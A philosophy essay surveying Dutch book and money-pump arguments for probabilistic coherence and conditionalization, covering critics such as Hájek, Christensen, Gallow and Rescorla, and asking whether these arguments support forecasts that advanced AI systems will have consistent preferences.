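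On this reading, it hardly matters whether an exploiter is even possible. But a double valuation may not be an inconsistency. Hájek points out that two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences, so an agent that prices them differently may only have failed to notice that they are equivalent, which is an omission rather than a contradiction. He adds that the distinction may make no difference for an ideal reasoner, who should avoid both faults. It matters more for real agents, which cannot check every equivalence.

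Cyclic preferences also have a fault even without any trading. If the professor has to choose among all three contracts at once, he will prefer one of the others to whichever he picks.

But this approach works less well for other axioms. Hájek finds the charge of inconsistency more plausible for violations of transitivity than for violations of continuity, which theorists impose more for mathematical convenience. A woman who is torn between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and declines to rank them, violates completeness without putting two values on the same thing. So an argument that relies on inconsistent valuation rather than losses does not justify all the axioms of expected utility theory.

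### Fair odds without preferences

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, thinks Ramsey and Skyrms misidentify the fault. Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow has made a mistake about the weather, and it is hard to believe that this mistake is fundamentally about how to value bets.

Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti could say that a merely possible exploiter was enough, because they defined degrees of belief in terms of betting preferences. Christensen rejects that definition. He argues that the probability axioms are interesting as a norm only if people can break them, for example by being confident that it will rain without being at least as confident that it will rain or snow. But if a belief can fail to produce the other beliefs it should, it can also fail to produce the preferences it should. He also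 imagines agents that have beliefs but no preferences. Such an agent would still be wrong to think rain more likely than rain or snow, even though it would have no preferences for anyone to exploit.

His own version of the argument doesn't require anyone to place a bet. It starts from the idea that a degree of belief *sanctions* certain odds as fair. If an agent believes something to degree 2/3, then, other things being equal, it ought to regard a bet on it at 2:1 odds as fair, though it need not want to bet. A set of odds is defective if someone could use it to inflict a sure loss and could work out how without knowing anything about the world. A single set of beliefs that sanctions a defective set of odds is itself defective.

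In a later version, which Hájek summarizes, Christensen considers "simple agents" that value only money and value every dollar equally, and then extends the lesson to everyone else. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) opens with the difficulty he wants to overcome, which is that the usual arguments for the probability axioms depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and it isn't clear that preferences should matter in assessing beliefs.

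Patrick Maher, another philosopher of probability, replied in 1997 that depragmatized arguments tend to beg the question against their most interesting opponents. For example, a detective with very little evidence might believe to degree 0.3 that the suspect is guilty and to degree 0.3 that he is innocent, and leave the rest uncommitted. If her degrees of belief sanction 30 cents as a fair price for buying *or* selling a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, they sanction selling a ticket on each claim for a total of 60 cents and then paying out $1. She would answer that her degrees of belief measure how far the evidence supports each claim, so 30 cents is the most she would pay for a ticket, but she would want much more to sell one. The argument therefore assumes what she denies, that her degrees of belief sanction the same price for buying and selling.

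Christensen anticipated part of this in considering the objection that the link between degrees of belief and fair odds comes from expected utility theory, which already presupposes the probability axioms. He answers that someone who knew nothing of the laws of probability could still find the link natural. He adds that he is not offering a conclusive proof, only showing that the axioms fit well with other intuitions about rational belief. That may be enough for readers who share the intuition about fair odds, but it gives the detective little reason to change her mind.

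### Death in Venice

Read literally, the argument is that an agent should avoid incoherence because a bookie could take its money. Hájek objects that this gives the agent a reason only if it thinks there is some chance that the bookie exists, means harm and will take whichever side of each bet the trap requires. He compares the bare possibility of a bookie with the possibility of a painful death in Venice. A person can rule out such a death by staying away from Venice, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. A sensible traveller considers how likely such a death is and how much she wants to see Venice.

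An agent can treat the bookie in the same way. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of meeting someone who would take $1,000 from it. Protection against that is worth about a tenth of a cent. If the time or computation needed to make its beliefs coherent is worth more than that, it does better to stay incoherent. If a defender insists that the agent take bookies more seriously, Hájek answers that the probability axioms should not dictate what anyone believes about a contingent matter like this.

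Gustafsson can accept all of this, because his principles are standards for judging preferences and don't imply that anyone should take precautions. An agent could agree that its preferences are irrational, expect never to lose anything because of them, and reasonably spend its effort on something else.

A real threat wouldn't settle the matter either. Hájek reports an example of Christensen's in which the "Bayesian Thought Police" torture everyone whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms. People would then have an excellent practical reason to comply, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with their beliefs as beliefs.

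### Refusing the bets, or winning them

The philosopher Henry Kyburg pointed out in 1978 that even an agent surrounded by bookies can refuse to bet. The football agent needs only arithmetic to see that the three bets together lose $5 in every case, so it can turn them all down without changing any of its degrees of belief.

Rabinowicz thinks that, in general, the schemes work only on agents that both violate the axioms and decide on each offer separately, rather than choosing a whole package at once. He therefore concludes that an agent had better satisfy the axioms if it wants to be able to decide issue by issue. The condition matters because deciding everything together is often burdensome or inconvenient, especially when the offers are spread over time. Rabinowicz thinks transitivity and the probability axioms have a strong claim to be requirements of rationality, but he doesn't think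 exploitation shows this.

Critics also attack the package principle, the assumption that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. Hájek gives the example of a person who needs a bus ticket. If one bet would pay too little for the fare but two together would pay enough, the pair is worth much more to her than the sum of their separate values. Frederic Schick attacked the principle in a 1986 paper and extended the objection to money pumps. Someone who has already made two swaps may not value the third as she would have valued it alone.

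Armendt regards this as an important criticism that his own reading does not remove. If the football agent may value the home and away tickets at $10 each but the pair at only $15, it has not put two prices on the same thing. Defenders also can't limit the argument to bets that don't affect each other's value. As Hájek notes, the argument would then miss an agent whose only violations involve bets that do affect each other's value, even though any violation is supposed to be irrational.

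The football agent can also profit from its incoherence. Because it regards its prices as fair in both directions, it will just as readily sell the home and away tickets for $10 each and buy the "no draw" ticket for $15, which leaves it $5 ahead whatever happens in the match. Hájek has stated the general result, which mirrors the Dutch book theorem. Whenever an agent's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, there is a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair and that together guarantee it a *gain*.

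At fair prices, then, the counterparty's choice of bets determines whether incoherence loses or earns the agent money. A profit-seeking bookie will choose bets that lose the agent money, but a careless or generous one might choose bets that earn it money.

The symmetry between sure gains and sure losses fails when prices can be better than fair. Any agent, coherent or not, will buy tickets that pay $1 on heads and $1 on tails if they are offered at 40 cents each, and will gain 20 cents for certain. A coherent agent can therefore still make sure gains, but incoherence leaves an agent open to sure losses. Hájek used this difference to repair the Dutch book argument. The repair supports the claim that incoherence is a fault, but it doesn't address how often an incoherent agent will meet the losing bets, or what happens if nobody chooses the bets and the prices are random.

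### Situations that punish the coherent

Preferential Invulnerability draws conclusions from merely possible situations, and some possible situations are bad for coherent agents. For example, a tyrant could fine everyone whose preferences satisfy the four axioms. If doing badly in some possible situation were enough to make preferences irrational, all preferences would be irrational, including coherent ones, because a tyrant could fine people for having any of them.

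Gustafsson's wording avoids this problem. The principle covers only situations that force an agent to *violate a requirement of rationality*, and being fined is not a violation. The tyrant's victim has no plan that would let her keep her money, so Unexploitability doesn't apply to her.

Endless series of offers are harder to deal with. In what Gustafsson calls the Infinite Money Pump, an exploiter offers an agent more and more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money so far, but if it accepts every offer, it has to give everything back and pay a penalty. It is surely rational to prefer more money to less, yet that preference seems to make each offer worth accepting. Hájek describes a similar case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as many as she can get, so each piece is worth taking, but she will be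 expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

Gustafsson argues that the Infinite Money Pump does not force anyone to pay. Suppose rationality did require the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, an agent with foresight would predict that accepting leads to the penalty and would refuse, which contradicts the supposition. However, the agent cannot avoid forgoing a sure benefit, because wherever it stops, it would have had more by stopping one offer later. This is why Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality.

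Defenders of Dutch book arguments also have to choose which losses show irrationality. Hájek observes that someone who had never studied chemistry could reasonably doubt that water is H₂O, although any bet against it is bound to lose. He also discusses a result from Abner Shimony (1955) about bets that can at best break even and might lose. An agent that is completely certain of a claim that logic alone doesn't guarantee will accept such a bet, because it will pay a full dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. But any agent that learns a fact for certain and updates its beliefs in the standard way becomes certain of such a claim, so if accepting these bets were irrational, learning from experience would be irrational too.

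Restricting the principle to violations of rational requirements therefore saves it, but a possible exploiter can then no longer show that a loss is irrational. The defender has to say beforehand which losses are irrational and defend that list by other means, mainly intuitions about cases. Someone who doubts that preferences need to be acyclic may also doubt the list.

The restriction also means that Unexploitability does not apply to Omohundro's driver, who circles between three cities, because there is no exploiter whose offers the driver could turn down. The driver's preferences are still irrational on this argument, but only because an exploiter *could* pump them, not because the driver wastes fuel.

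### From a verdict to a forecast

Even if all these replies succeed and cyclic preferences are irrational with or without an exploiter, a forecast about AI needs a further premise, that advanced systems will satisfy the requirements of rationality. Omohundro and Yudkowsky's reason for believing something like this was that a capable system will not waste resources.

But those who defend the normative claim give up that reason. Gustafsson and Armendt both answer that actual losses are irrelevant, so it doesn't matter if the exploiter never turns up. Armendt says explicitly that the norm against divided-mind inconsistency does not depend on the norm of promoting one's goals. He even allows that there may be "rich rewards for being inconsistent", and that pursuing them may then be the rational choice. Developers who train a system on such rewards should expect it to remain inconsistent.

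If a system with irrational preferences didn't count as advanced, the forecast would be true by definition, but it would not apply to systems that prove theorems or run companies and also have cyclic preferences over things that nobody ever offers them.

Rabinowicz's conditional conclusion is more useful for prediction because it identifies agents that would actually benefit from coherence. A system that makes thousands of separate purchases a day cannot weigh them all as one package, so consistent preferences could save it money. How much depends on how often the offers it receives combine into a loss.

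## Dutch books made over time

The football agent lost because its beliefs conflicted at a single moment. An agent whose beliefs are coherent at every moment can still lose for certain if it changes them in the wrong way between bets. Philosophers call a Dutch book diachronic when some of its bets come before new evidence arrives and some after. Diachronic books require more of the exploiter, but they extend the exploitation argument to learning, which matters for any system that keeps taking in new information.

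### Conditionalization and the argument for it

A football team is about to play a cup semi-final. An agent believes to degree 0.5 that the team will reach the final (call this claim E) and to degree 0.3 that it will win the cup (H). The agent's degree of belief in H *given* E is then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

Conditionalization is the rule that an agent that learns E, and nothing more, should then believe H as strongly as it previously believed H given E. For example, suppose an agent's credence in H is 0.3, and its credence in H given that the team wins the semi-final is 0.6. If it follows the rule, it will raise its credence in H to 0.6 when it learns only that the team has won.

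The philosopher David Lewis devised an argument for this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. Suppose the agent will instead believe H only to degree 0.5 after a semi-final win. Before the match, a bookie sells the agent two tickets at prices the agent considers fair. One costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the team wins the cup, but is refunded in full if the team misses the final. The other costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if the team reaches the final. If the team reaches the final, the bookie then buys a ticket from the agent for 50 cents, and the agent must pay $1 on it if the team wins the cup.

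| Result | Refundable cup ticket, bought for $0.60 | "Final" ticket, bought for $0.05 | Cup ticket, sold later for $0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the semi-final | $0 | −$0.05 | no trade | −$0.05 |
| Loses the final | −$0.60 | +$0.05 | +$0.50 | −$0.05 |
| Wins the cup | +$0.40 | +$0.05 | −$0.50 | −$0.05 |

In general, the loss is the gap between the two degrees of belief in H multiplied by the probability of E, which here is (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that in a set-up like this one no bookie can guarantee a loss for an agent that conditionalizes.

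The agent considers the first two tickets fair when it buys them, so by its own earlier beliefs only the last trade loses money. Before the semi-final, it thinks a cup ticket will be worth 60 cents if the team gets through, and it can foresee selling one for 50. Since the team has a 0.5 chance of getting through, the expected loss is 5 cents, which the earlier bets turn into a certain loss. Foresight protected the agent with cyclic preferences in the simple three-trade pump, but it doesn't protect this agent, because the bookie will come back with his offer whether or not the agent bought anything the first time. The agent would need some way of holding its later self to a plan, such as resolute choice.

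But the agent's mistake may have been paying 60 cents in the first place. If teams like this one win half of their finals, its later opinion is the better one. The sure loss is evidence that the two opinions don't fit together, but we can't tell from it which one should have been different.

### Two visits and a forecast

The bookie has to deal with the agent both before and after the semi-final, and he must know before the match which way the agent will depart from the rule. For an agent that will overreact to the news, he has to buy the refundable ticket first and sell one back later, as the bookie does in an example by William Talbott. A bookie who gets the direction wrong can lose money. Suppose he expects our agent to end up at 0.5, but it ends up at 0.7. If he still buys the last ticket at the agent's new price of 70 cents, the agent finishes 15 cents ahead.

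In a Dutch book made over time, unlike an ordinary change of mind, the direction of the change is known in advance. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* (2019), describes an agent that pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if some claim is true, then gets evidence against the claim and pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The agent has spent $1.20 and will get back $1, so it is certain to lose 20 cents. This isn't irrational, because the evidence might equally have gone the other way and nobody could have planned the second sale.

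An agent with no settled plan is hard to exploit. Susan Vineberg's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on Dutch book arguments credits this point to Bas van Fraassen, who observed in 1989 that the bookie has no guaranteed profit unless the agent commits in advance to a particular way of departing from conditionalization. Lewis's argument therefore counts against planning such a departure, but has much less force against an agent that waits for the news and then decides what to believe. Gallow notes that an agent disposed to pick its new beliefs at random is also safe.

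The bookie doesn't have to predict the agent's new belief if the agent will also bet on its own future opinions. Suppose that after a semi-final win the agent will toss a coin to decide whether to believe to degree 0.5 or 0.7 that the team will win the cup. The bookie sells it a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the team wins the cup, with a refund unless the team reaches the final *and* the agent ends up at 0.5. The agent gives that combination a probability of 0.25, so it will also pay 2.5 cents for a ticket that returns 10 cents if the combination comes about. If it does, the bookie buys the cup ticket back for 50 cents. The agent loses 2.5 cents in every case. The bookie still has to be able to observe the agent's new belief.

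### What the agent might have learned instead

Lewis's set-up also requires the things the agent might learn to form a partition, a list of claims of which exactly one is true. "The team won" and "the team lost" form a partition if the match must have a winner. Gallow shows that when the possible pieces of evidence overlap, a bookie can exploit agents that *do* conditionalize.

In his example, a participant in a psychology experiment is about to enter a room containing a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. If the room is dark, she will feel the object and learn only its shape, and if it is lit, she will learn only its colour. A truthful friend who has already been inside tells her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere. Suppose she still thinks the three objects are equally likely.

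If she learns "green", she rules out the blue sphere, and if she learns "sphere", she rules out the cube. Either way, her degree of belief in a green sphere rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can therefore pay her $2 for a ticket that pays $6 if the object is a green sphere, then sell it back to her for $3 when she comes out. She loses $1 whatever the object is, even though she has followed the rule exactly.

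She could not avoid this by moving to 1/2 before she goes in, because conditionalizing would then take her to 2/3 whatever she learned. If she started from 2/3, it would take her to 4/5, and so on without end.

A second participant's friend tells her that she will learn either "green" or "blue". Her possible evidence does form a partition, so she has to conditionalize to be safe from a Dutch book. If both women learn "green", they have the same prior beliefs and the same evidence, yet conditionalizing exposes only the first to a Dutch book. Gallow concludes that the Dutch book argument cannot support conditionalization as people usually state it. If rational agents avoid diachronic Dutch books, the right response to evidence depends on what else the agent might have learned, which is not an input to the rule.

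One reply is that the first participant will surely notice whether the light is on. "I felt a sphere in the dark" and "I saw something green" cannot both be true, so her possible evidence forms a partition after all if she conditionalizes on everything she notices. Gallow thinks Lewis had something similar in mind, since Lewis wrote about an idealized subject who never mistakes her evidence. Vineberg objects that this helps only such idealized subjects. Someone who reads the result of an experiment she didn't design may have had no idea what else she could have read, or whether she would have read anything.

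False evidence causes a different problem. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the team won its semi-final, and both the agent and the bookie believe it. The bookie pays 50 cents for a ticket on a team that is already out. When they discover the error, he also has to refund the first ticket, and the agent ends up 45 cents ahead. Michael Rescorla pointed out in 2020 that the standard theorems assume that whatever an agent becomes certain of is true. According to Pettigrew's *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2023), Rescorla has also offered an improved Dutch book argument that drops this assumption.

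### Reflection, and whether the argument proves too much

The book against the coin-tossing agent is an instance of one that van Fraassen published in 1984. He used it to argue for a principle he called Reflection, on which an agent should treat its future opinions as a guide to its present ones. Writing *P* for its present degrees of belief and *P*ₙₑw for its later ones, the principle is

$$P(H \mid P_{new}(H) = r) = r$$

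If an agent satisfies Reflection and is certain that tomorrow it will give rain a probability of 0.8, it must give rain that probability today. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection is open to a sure loss.

Most philosophers find the principle implausible. Vineberg retells Talbott's example of a woman who ate spaghetti last night and is 99% confident that she did. She expects to have forgotten the meal a year from now and, because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, to put the probability at 10%. Nobody thinks she should lower her confidence now. Yet a bookie could sell her a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night, then buy it back in a year for 10 cents. She would also have to forget the first sale, because otherwise she could infer from the 99 cents she paid that she had eaten spaghetti. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore dismisses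 the Dutch book because the bookie may have to use information that she lacks.

Christensen's 1991 counterexample involves no forgetting. A man has just swallowed a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly but will otherwise leave his mind clear. A bookie can buy a ticket from him now for a cent that pays out if he can fly, then sell him an identical one later for 99 cents. The bookie needs no information the man lacks. To satisfy Reflection, the man would have to become confident now that he can fly. If a diachronic Dutch book is enough to establish a requirement of rationality, it establishes this one. Many philosophers take that as a reason to distrust the argument for conditionalization too. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the Dutch book argument for Reflection fallacious. By 1995 van Fraassen himself no longer wanted to rely on Dutch book arguments,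 though he still thought them useful for finding principles.

Others have tried to keep the argument for conditionalization and drop the one for Reflection. Briggs observes in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that an agent that plans to break conditionalization loses money on the bets against it in every possible world, while an agent that violates Reflection avoids a loss in some worlds where its beliefs are different. On this view, the agent that violates Reflection has self-doubt, meaning that it suspects itself of incoherence, which can be sensible for someone who has taken a drug.

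Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2023) that the two cases differ in what the bookie has to know. To exploit a planned departure from conditionalization, he needs to know whether E is true, and here E is the result of a semi-final, which anyone can look up. To exploit a violation of Reflection, he needs to know the agent's new degree of belief, which he might misjudge. Suppose the coin-tossing agent ends up at 0.5 but the bookie thinks it ended up at 0.7, so he offers no further bets. If the team then wins the cup, the agent is 47.5 cents ahead. The agent may also misjudge its own degree of belief. Rescorla mentions a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty but has persuaded himself that he isn't confident at all.

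Rescorla proves that once such mistakes are possible, an agent that obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes faces no sure loss from violating Reflection, but an agent that follows any other updating rule still faces a sure loss. He leaves open whether that makes the other rules irrational. Because he considers what an actual exploiter could find out, his result makes the two arguments look less alike than they did in 1984.

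### One agent or two

Christensen draws a broader conclusion from his example. He accepts Dutch book arguments about beliefs held at one time but thinks diachronic ones rest on a confusion, which he illustrates with bets that he and his wife make on rain. He believes to degree 0.25 that it will rain, and his wife believes it to degree 0.5. A bookie bets him $1 against his $3 that it will rain, then bets his wife $2 against her $2 that it won't. Each considers their own bet fair. If it rains, he pays $3 and she wins $2, and if it stays dry, he wins $1 and she pays $2. The couple loses $1 either way, even though neither has irrational beliefs and spouses may disagree about the weather. Christensen sees no reason to treat a disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves more harshly.

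Skyrms (1993) replies that coherence over time is meant to apply to a strategy for updating, not to a mere pair of belief states. The agent in the cup example already has such a strategy before the semi-final. It believes H to degree 0.6 given E but plans to respond to E by believing H to degree 0.5. Christensen and his wife have no joint plan of this sort. The reply is good, but it covers only agents that plan, and Lewis's argument already applied to them.

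Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, denies that a sequence of choices can be irrational. He argues that rationality governs single decisions, because all an agent can do at a given moment is make a decision at that moment. He uses Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman with left-wing views who will inherit $100,000 at 60, by which age he expects to be a fervent conservative. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. Whether or not he signs, at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, and he will want to. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither gift than both. Yet at each age, making that age's gift is the better choice by his values at the time, whatever he does at the other age.

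Hedden compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Nobody infers that either prisoner was irrational. Likewise, the agent in the cup example makes each trade at a price it considers fair. Hedden makes an exception for an agent that knows it can bind its later self and fails to do so, because that agent could have chosen the better sequence at the start. He thinks cyclic preferences may well be irrational, but that the case against them has to rest on something other than these losses.

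Darrell Rowbottom argues that Christensen's couple are not as blameless as they seem, because they share a bank account and could easily talk to each other. He says that he consults his own wife before investing their joint money. Easwaran and Stern generalize this point in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, holding that people, or one person's earlier and later selves, are under rational pressure to have coherent beliefs when they share a goal and can coordinate in pursuing it.

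Easwaran and Stern give two cases from politics. In the first, Paul and Mitch are members of Congress from the same party. Paul thinks the stock market will probably rise and takes a step that will gain the party one point in the polls if it does and lose the party two points if it falls. Mitch thinks the market will probably fall and makes the opposite gamble. The party loses a point either way, and the two men should have talked. In the second case, Sheldon, a billionaire with a political action committee, wants the party to win as much as Paul does, but the law forbids them to coordinate. If Paul's and Sheldon's gambles combine to lose the party a point in the same way, Easwaran and Stern consider it bad luck rather than irrationality.

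The same test applies to one person over time. Memory and intention usually let a person's earlier and later selves cooperate closely, but an evening of heavy drinking can break that connection. A religious conversion can remove the shared goal, as it did for Saul on the road to Damascus, who might reasonably have seen his earlier self as a competitor. Easwaran and Stern conclude that conditionalization is not a universal requirement. They also think couples can usually ignore the possibility of a clever bookie in the car park, so on their view it matters which decisions the agents are actually likely to face.

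### An agent replaced between the bets

Artificial agents can change more abruptly than people. Suppose a company lets a forecasting model trade on its behalf. The model buys the refundable cup ticket for 60 cents, the company retrains it overnight, and the new version sells a cup ticket for 50. The company loses the money whether the two versions count as one agent or two. In Easwaran and Stern's view, we don't need to settle which they are. Both versions trade for the same account, so they have a common goal, provided that retraining hasn't changed what the model pursues. Whether they can coordinate depends on whether the company gives the new version a list of open bets and the reasons for them.

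Lost information makes this worse. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that an agent whose evidence deteriorates should keep the beliefs its earlier evidence supported, and that simple Dutch books would otherwise work against it. A replacement model that never had its predecessor's evidence has no such beliefs to keep, unless the company stored the old forecasts and passes them on.

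Lewis's argument applies poorly to retraining. The old model probably has no plan for what its successor will believe. Unlike learning that a team has won a match, retraining can also change many beliefs at once in response to data that the old model never listed as possible evidence. If anyone has an updating strategy, it is the developer. A bookie would have to know before his first bet which way the forecasts would move. Someone who has tried an early copy of the new version could know this, but anyone else would mostly be guessing.

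The company may also have good reason to want the versions to disagree. If the old model overrated teams that reach finals, keeping its 0.6 estimate in the new version would save the company 5 cents on this set of bets but make it overpay on all later ones. Settling the old model's open bets before switching would be cheaper.

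## Losses that need no adversary

Nobody plans the losses of Omohundro's circling driver, whereas the bookie in the cup example planned his profit before the semi-final. If incoherent agents often lose this way, the forecast about AI doesn't require exploiters, since almost any agent has to travel, divide a budget or buy at prices others set.

### Three taxis and no swindler

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky credits Omohundro with a version of the money pump set around San Francisco Bay. A traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, so she wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. In Arbital's retelling she wastes money instead. The taxi drivers earn fares from her but aren't exploiting her, because they charge her what they charge everyone and know nothing about her preferences.

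The traveller will keep going round the cycle only if she prefers each next city strongly enough to give up the fare and the time. An exploiter can cut his fee to a cent if necessary, but a taxi from Berkeley to San Jose has a high fare and takes perhaps an hour, whoever is riding. If her preferences are too weak to justify that, she stays where she is and loses nothing by having cyclic preferences.

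Foresight may not protect her. In the simple three-trade pump, the agent with foresight could stop after one swap only because each offer came once. Suppose the taxis run in one direction, from San Francisco to Berkeley to San Jose and back to San Francisco, and three are left today. She cares about which city she sleeps in and, a little, about the fares. If she is in San Francisco, backward induction gives the following.

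| Taxis left | If she lets this one go, she ends up in | If she takes it, she ends up in | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Francisco | Berkeley | Berkeley |
| 2 | Berkeley | San Jose | San Jose |
| 3 | San Jose | San Francisco | San Francisco |

The same pattern holds from the other two cities. With three taxis left, she therefore takes all three and sleeps in San Francisco, where she started, having paid three fares. The timetable has the same effect as the persistent exploiter who repeats any offer the agent refuses, though nobody wrote it with her in mind.

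The one-way route matters because if taxis ran in both directions, she would have to choose among all three cities at once, as the professor might among his contracts. Her pairwise preferences would then no longer determine what she does, and she might pick a city by habit and stay there.

An agent with cyclic preferences can lose without an adversary, even if it has foresight, but only if its options come up in a suitable order and each switch costs less than it is worth to the agent. An exploiter arranges offers to lead the agent back to where it started, while roads and timetables do this only by chance. Whether a traveller who remembers yesterday's fares would change her preferences is a separate question.

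### One price for a life

People can waste resources without having circular preferences. Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator, Robert, comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most of the people who read the story were angry that he even considered the question. But hospital equipment saves lives too. In Yudkowsky's version, the transplant saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. For the price of the transplant, Robert could buy ten machines and save 30 people, provided the hospital has enough patients for them. If he chooses the transplant, 29 more people die than had to, even though no adversary has exploited him.

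Suppose Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he funds a project that costs more per life than one he turns down, he can move money from the first to the second and save more people. In a plan that he can't improve, every project he funds therefore costs no more per life than any project he rejects. Some number λ must then lie between the two groups:

$$\max_{\text{funded}} \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{lives saved}} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \min_{\text{rejected}} \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{lives saved}}$$

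Economists call such a number a shadow price. It matches the best choices exactly only if the projects are small compared with the budget. Suppose Robert has $4 million left and the best remaining project would save 15 lives for $5 million. He can't afford it, so he takes one that saves 8 lives for $4 million. He hasn't made a mistake, even though he paid $500,000 per life and passed over a project at about $333,000 per life.

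λ depends on Robert's budget and on that year's list of projects, so it isn't the value he places on a life. If his budget halves next year, he may have to turn down everything that costs more than $100,000 per life. An observer would see his price fall sharply, although his goal is the same as before.

Two budgets can also have different prices per life at the same time without any waste. Suppose the law forbids Robert to move money between the emergency department and a vaccination programme. He might pay up to $800,000 per life in one and only $50,000 in the other, even though no reallocation open to him would save more lives. Efficiency requires a single price only among decisions that draw on the same money.

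The hospital argument also assumes that Robert is trying to save as many lives as possible. Yudkowsky notes that it breaks down if Robert cares more about saving a ten-year-old than a seventy-year-old. To show that consistency still matters, Yudkowsky turns to an example in which Alice starts with eight apples and an orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Holds afterwards |
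|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 apples | 2 oranges | 3 oranges |
| 2 | 1 orange | 2 apples | 2 apples, 2 oranges |
| 3 | 1 orange | 3 apples | 5 apples, 1 orange |

Alice bought two oranges for four apples each, then sold one for two apples and the other for three. She has three fewer apples and no more oranges than she started with, which is a loss however she values oranges, as long as she wants apples at all. Three stallholders could have posted these prices without knowing that she existed.

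This example doesn't assume a rate at which Alice should exchange one fruit for the other. But she loses only because she buys oranges and then sells them again. If she had eaten all three oranges after the first trade, she would have had none to sell. And if she valued oranges less the following month, an observer couldn't tell whether she had been inconsistent or had just had enough of them. To derive one stable utility function from her trades, the argument has to treat them as one decision problem and assume that her preferences don't change.

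### Gains nobody collects

Alice would have done better to refuse every trade, but an agent can also lose out by refusing. Yudkowsky imagines someone who credibly offers, in exchange for one apple, 1.1 apples if a coin lands heads, 1.1 if it lands tails and 1.1 if anything else happens. An agent whose degrees of belief in the three results add up to 0.9 values this deal at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples, so it refuses and misses a certain gain of a tenth of an apple.

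In another of his examples, a person can give up an apple and get an orange if a coin lands heads or three plums if it lands tails. If she values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple, she gets the equivalent of two apples on heads and one and a half on tails. Both are worth more than the apple she gives up, so refusing the trade is a mistake whatever she believes about the coin.

An agent that passes up a free gain follows a dominated strategy, even though nobody has pumped it. Being pumped means ending up with less than the agent would have had by doing nothing. An agent can avoid this by refusing every offer, but it then also misses every gain from trade. Suppose it refuses to trade an apple for an orange, and also refuses to trade an orange for two apples. Accepting both offers would have left it one apple better off.

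An exploiter has no reason to offer an agent a sure gain, because he earns nothing when the agent refuses it. Gustafsson's test of irrationality leaves out forgone gains. Arbital includes them in its statement of Dutch book arguments, according to which an agent with the wrong odds will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose or reject combinations that are certain to win.

The broader standard makes more sense for a forecast about capable systems. A company comparing two purchasing systems looks at what each has at the end of the year, so missing a dollar of gain counts as much as losing a dollar. Still, someone has to offer the free gain. In a market with many alert traders, others take most sure profits before a slower agent has a chance at them.

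### A bookie replaced by chance

A Dutch book depends on a bookie who chooses the bets. Suppose instead that chance sets the prices. A ticket pays $1 if some event happens, and its price *q* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent believes in the event to degree *c* and buys whenever the price is below *c*. Averaged over all possible prices, its payoff is

$$\int_0^c (1-q)\,dq = c-\frac{c^2}{2}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \int_0^c (-q)\,dq = -\frac{c^2}{2}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

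Suppose there are two such tickets, one on heads and one on tails, each with its own random price. The incoherent agent from the coin example believes in heads to degree 0.6 and in tails to degree 0.7. A second agent's degrees of belief are each 0.15 lower, at 0.45 and 0.55, so they add up to 1.

| Degrees of belief in heads and tails | Average payoff if heads | Average payoff if tails |
|---|---|---|
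| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.18 − 0.245 = 0.175 | 0.7 − 0.18 − 0.245 = 0.275 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.45 − 0.10125 − 0.15125 = 0.1975 | 0.55 − 0.10125 − 0.15125 = 0.2975 |
| Advantage of the second agent | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The incoherent agent does worse by an average of 2.25 cents per round however the coin lands, even though nobody has chosen its bets. The two agents act differently only when the heads ticket costs between 45 and 60 cents or the tails ticket costs between 55 and 70 cents, each of which happens 15% of the time. At those prices, only the incoherent agent buys. It pays an average of 52.5 cents for each extra heads ticket and 62.5 cents for each extra tails ticket, so it spends an extra 0.15 × (52.5 + 62.5) = 17.25 cents per round. Exactly one of the two kinds of ticket pays out, so it gets back 15 cents and loses the other 2.25.

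This loss is an average over the prices, and the incoherent agent can do better than the coherent one in a single round. If the heads ticket costs 50 cents, the tails ticket costs 90 and the coin lands heads, the incoherent agent makes 50 cents and the coherent one makes nothing.

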